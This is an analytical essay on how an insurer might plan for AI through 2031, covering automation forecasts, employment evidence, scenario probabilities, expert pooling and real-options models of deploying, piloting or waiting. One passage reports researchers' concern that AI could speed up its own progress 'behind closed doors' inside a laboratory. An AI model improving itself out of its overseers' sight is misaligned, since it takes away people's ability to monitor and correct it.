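Some of what a good handler knows is not in any manual. A handler may remember that one garage tends to charge for parts it did not fit, or sense from a phone call that a customer has misunderstood a question. In an interview reported in Business Today's *Don't be taken by the hype* (2025), Acemoglu argued that most real work depends on such tacit knowledge and on adapting it to the situation. He said that models trained on people's past decisions will not get much better than those people.

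That last point matters less for automation than it may seem. An insurer does not need a system that outperforms its handlers if one that matches them costs a tenth as much. In areas such as mathematics, developers can also now train models on the results of the models' own attempts, so performance is no longer limited by imitating people. Missing context is a more serious problem. If nobody recorded why the insurer stopped trusting a particular garage, a more intelligent model will not find the reason in the files, though it might infer it from a pattern in the invoices.

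The insurer also remains responsible for an agent's mistakes, such as wrongly refusing a claim for a serious injury. Human handlers make such mistakes too, but the insurer knows from decades of experience how often they happen and what they cost. It has no such record for an agent, and the supplier may replace the model before the insurer can build one. A cautious insurer would therefore limit the agent to small claims for a time, even if the agent were already better than its staff.

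### Why organisations change slowly

Acemoglu estimates that by the end of the 2020s, AI will be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20% of the work in the US economy. Judging from how electricity and computers spread, he expects firms to automate only a quarter of that work within ten years, which gives his figure of 5%. He expects this to add about 1.5% to GDP over the decade.

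He calls the figure "no more than a guesstimate", according to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*. Both inputs are open to dispute. If AI could do 40% of the work and firms automated half of that, the result would be 20%, four times his estimate. He concedes that models have improved faster than he and other experts expected, but he thinks the forecast is holding up because he sees few products that firms can adopt easily and that change how they produce things.

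Acemoglu argues that AI will spread slowly because firms must do more than buy the technology. They also have to reassign tasks between people and machines, retrain specialists and redesign the process around the new division of work. Like others, he compares AI with electricity, which only about half of factories and homes used in the 1920s, some 40 years after the first central power stations opened. He thinks this reorganization could take even longer than electrification did.

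The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the fullest version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Like Sarma and colleagues, they separate what AI can do from what organisations do with it, and they argue that better models speed up invention much more than changes to a firm's structure, rules and habits. They therefore expect the economic effects to take decades, with people increasingly employed to specify what AI should do and to supervise it. They also warn against judging adoption by the number of users. In one survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but this use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

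In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied that many professionals had begun using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to approve. They also thought earlier technologies would be a poor guide once AI became as capable as people, because such AI could do much of the work of adapting to a firm.

The disagreement is partly about whether an agent resembles a machine or a new employee. Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings to benefit from electric motors, but a firm does not reorganise for each person it hires. An agent that could read the insurer's manuals, use the same screens as a claims handler and ask colleagues about unclear cases would need far less reorganisation than Acemoglu assumes. The insurer would still have to decide how much the agent may pay out and who answers for its decisions. Managers settle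 these questions for a new employee over months, which is slower than a software update but much faster than electrification.

### Whether automated tasks mean fewer jobs

If AI did half of every handler's tasks, the insurer would not necessarily employ half as many handlers. McCrory points out that no occupation in the US Labor Department's database has all of its tasks handled by Anthropic's model Claude, and that complex work still needs people to direct the system and catch its errors. The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) argues that people who predict the end of office work underrate what other people's jobs involve. Faster output in one part of a firm may also create more work for the people who coordinate it.

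The economist Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management expects people to buy more legal, consulting and financial services as these become cheaper (Fortune, 2026). His argument relies on the Jevons paradox. When steam engines began to use coal more efficiently, Britain burned more coal, because steam power became worth using in many more places. Amodei's remark about the last 10% of a job depends on the same effect. If each worker becomes ten times as productive, employment stays level only if customers buy ten times as much of the product.

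In some kinds of work, lower prices might create enough new demand to preserve jobs. A small business that cannot afford a lawyer today could become a regular client if advice cost a tenth as much. But settling insurance claims more cheaply would not cause more accidents. An insurer could use some of the time it saved to investigate more claims or explain its decisions better, and lower premiums might attract customers from rivals, but the number of claims would still limit the work across the industry. Claims handling therefore seems more exposed to job losses than law or software, even if AI is equally capable in all three.

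Amodei himself qualified the argument in May, noting that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, according to another report by Fortune (2026). Even if new demand eventually employs everyone, it could come too late for a handler who loses a job in 2028.

### What firms report

ITPro's *CEOs aren't seeing any AI productivity gains* summarizes a survey of about 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). About 70% of firms used AI, from 59% in Australia to 78% in the US. Yet about 90% of executives said AI had had no effect on employment over the previous three years, and 89% saw no effect on productivity. A quarter of the top executives did not use AI, and two-thirds used it for at most 1.5 hours a week.

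The survey is good evidence that buying AI has so far changed little in most firms, but weaker evidence about the next three years. Most of the period it covers came before agents could do long tasks, and an executive may not notice a small gain in one department. The report notes that earlier studies found large gains in customer support and writing.

The executives also forecast that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%, a cut the survey report equates to 1.75 million jobs. Employees expected employment to rise by 0.5%. In a department of 400 handlers, a 0.7% cut would mean losing about three people. The 0.7% is an average over all kinds of firms and jobs, so cuts in claims departments could be much larger. Still, it is far smaller than a loss of half of all entry-level office jobs.

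Results can sound far more dramatic when a survey covers only whether a cut will happen. IBTimes UK's *99% of CEOs Expect AI Layoffs by 2028* (2026) reports a survey by the consulting firm Mercer in which 99% of chief executives expected AI to reduce their headcount within two years. A chief executive with 400 staff would count towards the 99% whether they expected to lose three posts or 200. The two surveys may therefore conflict much less than it seems from their headlines.

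Adoption figures depend just as much on how the question is worded. In its regular business survey, the US Census Bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services. In late 2025 it began asking about AI in any business function, and the reported share rose from about 10% to about 17%. Most of that rise came from the change in wording. The NBER's figure for the US is higher still, at 78%. The mix of firms in a survey also matters, because larger firms use AI more and most American businesses are small.

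Records of actual use are more detailed. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) describes a study, published by Anthropic in January 2026, of a sample drawn from 2 million conversations with Claude. In 52% of the sampled conversations on Anthropic's chat service, people worked with the model, and in 45% they handed it a task to complete. Because these shares cover only people who already use one chatbot, we cannot infer from them how many firms have built an agent into their claims process, or how many handlers those firms will need afterwards.

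### What employment data show

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) presents a measure, devised for Anthropic, of how exposed jobs are to AI. It combines what language models could in theory do with what people actually use them for, and gives extra weight to uses in which the model does the task itself. McCrory's July update found that unemployment had not worsened for workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate, relative to workers in less exposed jobs. Overall US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026.

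If AI were already replacing office workers on a large scale, this comparison should have shown it. McCrory works for a company that benefits from reassuring news about jobs, but he relied on government data that others can check. A more important limitation is that unemployment figures for an occupation can miss people looking for their first job, because government statistics assign unemployed people to an occupation by their last job. For example, a graduate who looks for a first job in claims handling and finds nothing does not count as an unemployed claims handler.

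In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records covering millions of American workers to compare jobs with different exposure to AI within the same firms. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% relative to other jobs since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. In an August 2026 update, they found no widespread displacement but put the gap for young workers at 19%.

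The gap is large, and it is in the group that Amodei's forecast concerns, but it is less clear whether AI caused it. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and software companies, which employ many young people in exposed jobs, had hired heavily before that. People can also do many exposed jobs from home, where firms may find beginners harder to train. These factors could have made employers less willing to hire young people for such jobs even if AI had no effect.

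The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) adds evidence of a general slowdown, finding that seasonal hiring of American teenagers had weakened even in sectors that AI hardly affects. A general slowdown explains why young people in general have had trouble finding work, but not why those in jobs exposed to AI have done worse than others at the same firm. In its 2026 *Employment Outlook*, the OECD judged the evidence on AI and young people's jobs to be mixed, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Reportedly Floated Immersive Video Games*.

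Even if AI caused the whole gap, a manager could not forecast its size in 2029 by extending the rise from 13% to 19%. Firms can stop hiring beginners fairly cheaply, and they may do so in response to both what AI already does and how they expect it to improve. The decision to replace experienced handlers, by contrast, depends on AI's reliability and on reorganising the work, neither of which hiring figures measure.

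## Turning two disagreeing forecasts into scenarios

The insurer's directors now have two disputed forecasts, one for superintelligence and one for office automation. If they reduce both to a single question, such as whether AI will be "fast" or "slow", they leave out the futures in which only one of the two arrives.

### How one could arrive without the other

Suppose a laboratory's AI takes over its research in 2028 and produces a superintelligent system a year later. The laboratory might keep the system to itself because it thinks release would be dangerous, because a government objects, or because its chips are worth more running research than settling insurance claims. The insurer might not know the system exists. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*.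 One of the two concerns the researchers raised most often was AI speeding up its own progress "behind closed doors". Twenty-five interviews cannot show how likely this is, but people close to the work take it seriously.

Office automation without superintelligence would not need a scientific breakthrough. If AI research stalled in 2027, developers could still make existing models cheaper and more reliable, and a small gain in reliability at each step makes a model much more likely to process a whole claim correctly. Most claims require care more than brilliance, so a model that could never improve AI research might still handle them well.

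### Three disputes and where they lead

Sarma and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about dates to three questions. The first is whether scaling up present methods with more computing power and data will produce AGI. Optimists point out that performance has improved predictably as computing power has grown by several orders of magnitude. Doubters think that models lack an understanding of cause and effect, and by one estimate developers may use up the stock of good public text between 2026 and 2032. Some doubters add that present systems could not invent the methods needed to replace them, in which case automating AI research would not get around the problem. The best evidence would come from testing whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle problems unlike those in their training.

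The second question is how quickly AGI would change the economy once it existed (diffusion). The third is how fast AI would improve after matching people at key cognitive tasks (takeoff). Some researchers expect years of progress within months. Others expect a gradual rise, visible to outsiders, over several years. A third group expects shortages of hardware, data or ideas to delay superintelligence until a decade or more after research is fully automated.

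A director who thinks that scaling is enough, takeoff is fast and firms adopt quickly should expect both superintelligence and office automation soon. Sarma and colleagues date AGI to the late 2020s or early 2030s on this view. If the director holds the first two views but expects firms to adopt slowly, superintelligence would arrive without office automation, and the economy might not change much until the 2040s or later. A director who thinks AGI needs new methods would expect it in the mid-2030s at the earliest, and perhaps after 2050, so superintelligence would fall outside a five-year plan.

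None of the positions Sarma and colleagues describe leads to office automation alone. They mention that modest improvements could spread quickly and transform the economy, but they define the diffusion question as what happens once AGI-level capabilities exist. That leaves out AI that falls short of AGI but is good enough to settle claims. This omission is serious for an insurer, and the directors should add the case themselves.

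### How much depends on the wording

The 2047 and 2116 dates both come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave the same chance for every occupation by 2116.

For both questions, respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the 69 years between these dates should not be read as the time firms would take to adopt the technology. Sarma and colleagues read the gap that way in their summary, writing that the later estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates ought to be close.

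Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know what causes it. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction about adoption, or thought about physical work only when the question mentioned occupations. Those who answered the second question had just considered specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made full automation seem harder. The gap persisted in a later round of the survey, run in December 2024, which gave 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

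Even with the same definition, forecasts depended heavily on how the question was asked. Researchers who had to name the year by which machines had a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away. Others gave a probability for each of several given years, and their answers implied that the 50% point was 34 years away.

The insurer's plan ends in 2031, so the chance of each event by then matters more to it than the 50% date. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), the published curve for tasks reaches 20% in 2031, while the curve for occupations does not reach 10% until 2037. Asking about tasks rather than occupations therefore at least doubles the probability by 2031. That is a large effect, but it is easier to plan around than the 69-year gap between the 50% dates. Neither curve forecasts when firms will actually use such machines.

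### Four scenarios for the insurer

The directors can now write down four scenarios, provided they first agree on what would count as superintelligence and as office automation. Superintelligence counts if some laboratory has it by the end of 2031, even if nobody can buy it. Office automation counts only if organisations are actually using AI for most of their computer work by then.

Suppose, for illustration, that the directors put the chance of superintelligence at 30% and the chance of office automation at 35%. To calculate the probabilities of the four scenarios, they must also estimate how likely office automation would be if superintelligence arrived. The table shows the results for estimates of 50% and 80%.

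| Scenario | What the insurer would see at the end of 2031 | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Better software than today, with handlers still deciding most claims | 50% | 59% |
| Office automation only | Affordable agents settling most claims across the industry, and little further progress in AI research | 20% | 11% |
| Superintelligence only | Laboratories with systems far beyond any product in use at an insurer | 15% | 6% |
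| Both | Agents settling most claims, while the models behind them keep changing quickly | 15% | 24% |

The arithmetic starts with the last row. At 50%, the chance of both events is 0.30 × 0.50 = 15%. Subtracting this from 30% leaves 15% for superintelligence only, and subtracting it from 35% leaves 20% for office automation only. The remaining 50% is the chance of neither. At 80%, the chance of both is 24%, and the other rows follow in the same way.

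"Neither" becomes more likely when superintelligence is better at automating offices because the table holds the overall chance of office automation at 35%. If more of that 35% belongs to futures with superintelligence, less is left for futures without it, where the chance falls from about 29% (20/70) to about 16% (11/70). A director who has only become more impressed by what superintelligence could do has no reason to lower the chance of office automation without it. That director should leave "neither" at 50% and "office automation only" at 20%, move nine points from "superintelligence only" to "both", and raise the overall chance of office automation to 44%.

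Informed people would dispute the inputs too. Ord, in the Forethought essay, gives transformative AI about a one in five chance within five years. Kokotajlo's distribution from before November 2026 implied a 63% chance of AI that matches top experts by January 2033. Superintelligence is a higher bar than matching top experts, so 30% is within the range of serious opinion but is not a consensus. The 35% for office automation would look far too high to a director who shares Acemoglu's view of how slowly firms change. That director might say 10% overall, and 20% if superintelligence arrived. The chance of neither would then be 66%, and superintelligence alone would come next at 24%.

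### How closely the two events are linked

The strongest reason for a figure like 80% is that a superintelligent system could remove many of the obstacles to its own use. It might work out how to read the insurer's old records, write the tests that a regulator wants and learn the job from the handlers. One reason for a lower figure is that if superintelligence arrived in 2030, insurers would have only about a year to put it to work before the plan ended, and its developer might not sell it during that year. Sarma and colleagues note that people who expect a gradual takeoff usually think capability and economic change will stay closely linked, while those who expect a rapid one think the two could diverge.

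Chivers (2026) reports in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* that economists, technology workers and forecasters linked the fastest AI progress to economic growth not seen since the Second World War and to fewer people in the labour force. The directors need conditional forecasts like this one, although it covers the whole economy by 2030 rather than claims departments.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present work by 2030, against 5% of US workers. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This suggests that the two groups disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and much less about the consequences.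 Both could be wrong about the consequences, since neither has seen AI do 80% of most people's work.

A figure between 50% and 80% seems reasonable for a five-year plan, and the lower end seems safer if superintelligence is more likely to arrive late in the period than early. The directors lose little by keeping both columns of the table.

### Pooling the experts

The directors also need a way to combine many experts' forecasts into one input, such as the 30%. Ord argues that a planner should respond to lasting disagreement among experts with a broad probability distribution. A planner who adopts one expert's narrow range must believe that equally well-informed people, often from other fields, have almost no chance of being right. Ord suggests that mixing the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil is a reasonable option. In the simplest mixture, the planner averages the experts' probabilities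 for each year.

If three experts put the chance of superintelligence by 2031 at 10%, 20% and 60%, the average is 30%. Adamczewski discusses averaging the odds geometrically instead, by multiplying them together and taking the cube root, which gives 26%. If the most sceptical expert had said 0.1% rather than 10%, the ordinary average would fall only to 27%, but the geometric one would fall to about 7%. The geometric method makes sense only if the planner trusts that people who say 0.1% mean it. Many don't deserve that trust on a question this uncertain, so the ordinary average seems the better default.

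An average can hide what experts think. Adamczewski found that survey answers on automating every occupation by 2080 or 2100 formed one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. A pooled figure in the middle would describe hardly anyone's view. The directors should therefore keep the separate forecasts next to the pooled one and check whether their decision depends on which one they use.

A more basic objection to pooling is that experts often share sources, friends and employers. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI laboratories belong to the same social networks and face similar incentives, so their errors may be correlated, which would make adding more forecasters much less useful. If the errors of 20 forecasters have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging their forecasts reduces error about as much as averaging two independent forecasts (20/(1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9).

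Opinion inside one company can be very uniform. In a survey by Sacher and colleagues, 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The staff have seen models that the public has not, so they may well know better. But they also hear the same arguments every day and have a stake in the company's success. The directors could not learn which explanation for the gap matters more by polling another hundred staff.

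Leaving the companies out creates the opposite problem. Portfolio notes that the AI Impacts survey probably includes too few researchers from leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences the survey samples from. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were also more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading laboratories. One rough remedy is to average within each group and then across groups, so that company researchers, academics, economists and professional forecasters count equally. Choosing the groups requires judgment, but this method stops the largest or most vocal group from dominating the result.

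### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can affect what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues compare such forecasts with Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about the pace of progress in computer chips. The semiconductor industry then built its technology roadmaps around it, and companies kept to the pace because they expected their rivals to. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

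Predictions that superintelligence is near can likewise attract the money and researchers that bring it nearer. They can also delay it by alarming governments or by persuading developers to slow down, as Amodei proposed. Data centres built in the hope of superintelligence also make office agents cheaper to run, and strict new rules could hold back both superintelligence and office agents. This gives the directors another reason to treat the two events as linked.

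Insurers can collectively change when office work is automated, even though no single insurer will change when superintelligence arrives. If most of them expect office automation by 2031 and stop training new claims handlers, they may run short of experienced staff and have to automate with whatever systems are on sale. That rush to automate would not be independent evidence that the forecast was right about the technology.

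## Deploying now, running a pilot, or waiting

The insurer has to choose a first step before anyone knows which of the four scenarios will happen. It can install a claims system now, run a pilot, or wait. Economists studied similar decisions about canals, patents and copper mines long before language models existed.

### What it is worth to decide later

Suppose an insurer is considering a claims system that costs $50 million, which it cannot get back. The system will be worth either $80 million or $30 million, with equal chances, and in a year the insurer will know which. Buying today gains $5 million on average, since the average value is $55 million. If the insurer waits, it buys only in the good case. That gives it a 50% chance of gaining $30 million a year from now, which is worth about $14 million today at an interest rate of 8%. Waiting is therefore worth about $9 million more than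 buying today, and it is the better choice unless the insurer would lose more than that in savings over the year.

The $9 million is option value, the value of being able to decide later. It depends on the purchase being irreversible, because if the insurer could get a full refund, it could buy the system today and return it in the bad case.

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) gives a general rule for investments whose value moves up and down at random. A firm should wait until the benefits exceed the cost by a margin, and more uncertainty makes the margin larger. In one example, the interest rate is 2% and the project's value varies by about 14% a year, with no expected growth. The firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out this approach, known as real options, in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*.

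Some evidence suggests that firms behave this way. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compares the theory with the decisions of Canadian copper mines and finds that it explains them well, while the simpler rule of investing whenever benefits exceed costs does not. However, mining companies can check the price of copper every day, and an insurer has no equally clear measure of how much AI has improved.

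The insurer also cannot find out whether its records are good enough, or how often a system misreads its policies, without trying the system on its own claims.

### A model with three choices

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) adds running a pilot as a third choice besides deploying now and waiting. Gaurav Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and enterprise software, and he discloses that he may hold investments that the subject affects. His model is theoretical, and he chose its numbers to illustrate the argument rather than estimating them from any firm's results.

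The model has two dates, now and later. At each date, a firm running an AI system earns A × k × m, where A is how much the work matters, k is how good the firm is at using AI, and m is how good the available AI is (the "frontier").

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Economic importance of the work | 1 |
| k₀ | The firm's present ability to use AI | 0.8 |
| m₀ | The frontier now | 1 |
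| M | The frontier later, which is uncertain | Varies |
| μ | The expected value of M | 1.8 |
| I | Cost of full installation, which the firm cannot recover | 2 |
| p | Cost of a pilot | 0.12 |
| d | Ability gained from full deployment | 0.2 |
| ℓ | Ability gained from a pilot | 0.4 |
| δ | What one unit of later money is worth now | 0.95 |
| ρ | Modularity, from 0 to 1 | 0.2 or 0.8 |

Modularity is the share of later AI progress that an installed system can gain from without the firm paying the installation cost again. If modularity is zero, the system stays as good as it was on the first day. If it is one, the system is always as good as the newest AI.

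A firm that deploys now pays for installation, earns money at both dates and takes up part of the later progress:

Deploy = A·k₀·m₀ − I + δ·A·(k₀ + d)·[m₀ + ρ(μ − m₀)]

A firm that waits sees M first and installs the system only if that pays. E stands for the average over all possible values of M:

Wait = δ·E[the larger of A·k₀·M − I and 0]

A firm that runs a pilot has the same choice later, but is better at using AI by then:

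Pilot = −p + δ·E[the larger of A·(k₀ + ℓ)·M − I and 0]

At a modularity of 0.2, a firm that deploys now earns 0.8 and pays 2, for an initial loss of 1.2. Its system gains a fifth of the expected improvement of 0.8, so it later performs as if the frontier were 1.16. The firm's ability has risen to 1.0 by then, so it expects to earn 1.16, which is worth 1.102 now. Deploying now is therefore worth 1.102 − 1.2 = −0.098.

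A firm that waits still has an ability of 0.8, so installation pays only if M exceeds 2.5. Under the spread of outcomes that Tewari assumes, the chance of that is about 5%, so waiting is worth only 0.014. After a pilot, the firm's ability is 1.2 and installation pays if M exceeds 1.67, which has a chance of about 57%. The pilot is worth 0.117 after its cost. If full installation cost $50 million, the pilot would cost $3 million and be worth about $3 million net of its cost, while deploying now would lose about $2.5 million.

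Raising modularity to 0.8 changes the answer. Deploying is then worth 0.358, and the other two values stay the same because they do not depend on ρ. Deployment ties with the better of the other two choices at

ρ* = (value of that choice − value of deploying at zero modularity) / [δ·A·(k₀ + d)·(μ − m₀)]

which here is (0.117 + 0.25)/0.76, or about 0.48. The firm should deploy now if its system's modularity is above that threshold.

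### Why faster progress can favour delay

The same formulas give the following values for other combinations of expected frontier and modularity.

| Expected frontier (μ) | Modularity (ρ) | Deploy | Pilot | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.6 | −0.022 | −0.103 | 0.000 | Wait |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Pilot |
| 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.206 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Deploy |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Deploy |
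| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Pilot |
| 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.548 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Pilot |

At a modularity of 0.6, a firm should wait if it expects slow progress, deploy now if it expects moderate progress, and run a pilot and commit later if it expects fast progress. As the expected frontier rises from 1.8 to 2.4, deploying now becomes more valuable, but a pilot gains more value because a firm that ran one can install the newest system and get all of the extra progress, while an early deployer gets only 60% of it. The minimum modularity at which deploying now is the best choice falls from 0.66 to 0.48 as the expected frontier rises from 1.4 to 1.8, then climbs to 0.73 at 2.4.

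Expecting AI to improve quickly is therefore not automatically a reason to install a system now, which Tewari calls the "AI waiting paradox". In his model, a wider spread of outcomes around the same average also makes waiting and piloting more valuable, because the firm can decline to install if AI performs poorly, but it doesn't change the value of deploying now.

### Changing the assumptions

That last result depends on the model's assumption that an early deployer can never pay again to install a newer system, although real firms often replace software. If the firm could pay the full cost of 2 again, then at a modularity of 0.2 it would do so once M passed 3.5. Uncertainty would then also raise the value of deploying early, because the firm would reinstall only after unusually good progress.

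This correction matters for the theory but hardly changes the example. M has only about a 0.3% chance of passing 3.5, so the right to reinstall adds about 0.001 to the value of deploying. Even if a second installation cost half as much as the first, that right would add about 0.03, and the pilot would still have a much higher value.

How much the firm learns matters far more. The example assumes that the firm learns twice as much from a pilot as from full deployment. Tewari offers no evidence for this, and acknowledges that the firm may learn more from deployment because it sees how the system copes with real work. If the firm learned 0.2 from a pilot, the same as from deployment, the pilot's value would fall from 0.117 to −0.045, which is worse than waiting, and the modularity needed for deployment would drop to 0.35.

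Tewari also assumes that learning is certain. If a pilot instead produces either 0.4 of learning or none, and the firm knows which before deciding whether to install, then the pilot beats waiting only when its chance of success is above about 54%. This calculation omits the value of finding that the work is unsuitable for AI, which could save the insurer $50 million.

However, the model's short time horizon makes pilots less attractive, because a firm that installs later has only one period to earn back the whole cost. If every system kept earning for one more period, with no further learning or progress, then at a modularity of 0.2 deploying would be worth 0.95, waiting 0.77 and piloting 1.98. A pilot that taught only 0.2 would still be worth 1.31. So the case for a pilot is weak if a late system has little time to pay for itself, but much stronger with more time.

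Tewari's affiliation is more of a reason to question the values he chose than to doubt his formulas, which anyone can recompute. An investor in enterprise software gains when firms buy pilots or full systems, and gains nothing when they wait.

The model also reduces AI's ability to a single number, but a system that gets much better at mathematics may not get any better at judging a neck injury. Tewari admits that this is a simplification, and that a firm might make different choices for different work if the model included several kinds of ability. The insurer could deploy a system that reads invoices, run a pilot on small motor claims and wait on injury claims. It would then need to estimate the cost, the likely learning and the modularity separately for each.

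### Modularity in practice

The insurer can judge how modular a system is by looking at what it would have to change if it switched models. If its payment rules, test claims and connections to old records are all built into one supplier's product, it would have to rebuild them. Keeping them in its own software and calling the model from there would let it replace the model without changing much else.

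Buyers often want features that make it harder to switch systems later. For *The GenAI Divide*, a report from MIT's Project NANDA, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) interviewed people at 52 organisations. They found that 66% of executives wanted systems that learn from feedback and 63% wanted ones that retain context. The chief information officer of a financial services firm told them that once a firm has trained a system on its workflows, "the switching costs become prohibitive".

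How easily the insurer can change suppliers depends a lot on who keeps the record of corrections. When a handler corrects a wrongly refused claim, the insurer can store the claim, the mistake and the right answer in its own database and use them with any later model. If only the supplier has these records, each correction makes the supplier harder to leave. Long contracts also make leaving harder, even when the software would be easy to replace.

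Modularity also costs money, and Tewari notes that it can make a system slower and more complicated. His model includes none of these drawbacks. In his example, raising modularity from 0.2 to 0.8 changes the best choice from a pilot worth 0.117 to a deployment worth 0.358. The gain of 0.241, or about $6 million on a $50 million installation, suggests a limit on what to pay for the added modularity. A firm that paid more would have done better to run the pilot.

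### Whether the savings last long enough

A system that works well can still be a bad purchase if AI soon changes how the whole business operates. The insurer might spend years fitting a system to its claims department before agents make that way of handling claims obsolete.

Suppose the system saves b a year, the interest rate is r, and each year there is a chance h that AI remakes the business and ends the savings. Their value today is then about

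b / (r + h)

because the insurer discounts each year's savings both for the delay and for the chance that they have already stopped. With savings of $10 million a year and an interest rate of 8%, a system that kept working forever would be worth $125 million. If it cost $50 million, it would break even at an h of 12%, since 10/(0.08 + 0.12) = 50. At that rate, there is an even chance that the savings end within about 5.8 years (ln 2/0.12), or by some time in 2032.

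The directors only need to agree on whether AI is more likely than not to remake claims handling before 2032. A director who expects superintelligence in 2029 but slow adoption by insurers might still choose a low h.

Breaking even shows only that buying now is no worse than never buying. To decide between buying now and waiting, the insurer can return to McDonald and Siegel, who show that a chance of the benefits dropping to zero has the same effect as a higher interest rate. If nobody expects the project's value to grow, the benefits should reach ε/(ε − 1) times the cost before the firm invests, where ε is the solution above 1 of

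r + h = ½σ²ε(ε − 1)

and σ is how much the project's value varies in a year. The table uses 20% for σ, which is about as much as the stock market varies. It starts from the chance that AI remakes the business within five years and converts it into a constant yearly chance.

| Chance within five years | Yearly chance (h) | Value of the savings | Value needed to buy now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | $99 million | $78 million |
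| 35% | 8.6% | $60 million | $71 million |
| 45% | 12.0% | $50 million | $69 million |
| 60% | 18.3% | $38 million | $66 million |

A director who puts the chance at 10% should buy now. At 35%, the figure the directors used for office automation, the system is worth more than its cost, but not by enough to justify giving up the option to wait. At 60%, it is worth less than its cost. The value needed to justify buying now falls as h rises, because a firm that waits is more likely to lose the opportunity.

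These figures are rough. A constant h makes a complete change as likely next year as in 2031, and few forecasters believe that. Some of the savings might also outlast the change. If half of them came from cleaner records that stayed useful, the system would be worth $87.5 million at an h of 12% (5/0.08 + 5/0.20), not $50 million. This is another reason to spend first on the parts of an installation that any later system could use.

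### How often pilots reach production

Published failure rates for corporate AI projects range from 2.5% to 95%, mostly because they measure different things. The 95% figure, for companies' generative AI pilots, spread through *MIT report*, a Fortune newsletter by Estrada (2025) with the figure in its headline.

The 95% figure comes from Challapally and colleagues, who found that 60% of organisations had evaluated AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully put one into use. The 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Of those that did, a quarter succeeded. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, 50% of organisations had run a pilot and 40% had succeeded, so four out of five of those that ran a pilot succeeded.

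The study's design is weak in other ways. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) points out that the chart behind the 5% figure does not explain its sample sizes. If the figure refers to the 52 organisations interviewed, it means two or three of them. A pilot counted as a success only if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so one that helped a little could count as a failure. BigDATAwire also raises this objection. The researchers observed results for six months, but large firms typically took nine months or longer to go from pilot to full use, so some of the "failures" may have been unfinished.

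Challapally and colleagues mainly blame tools that do not learn or remember, and recommend systems that do. Their group, Project NANDA, develops infrastructure for such systems, so their explanation deserves more caution than their counts.

S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) gives a more moderate figure, that firms scrap 46% of their AI proofs of concept before production. It also found that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI projects rose from 17% to 42% in a year. The survey had about 1,000 respondents, but they were estimating how many projects their organisations had dropped. It also ran in October and November 2024, before agents could do much of the work they can do now. Mondaq's *Your AI Pilot Was Designed to Succeed*, a consultancy's article from October 2026, repeats the figures without giving their date.

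The News International's *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026) misreports another survey. In Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), 25% of respondents said that their organisation had moved at least 40% of its AI experiments into production. A firm that had moved 39% would not be in that 25%. The average share of experiments that reached production could therefore be anywhere from 10% to nearly 55%.

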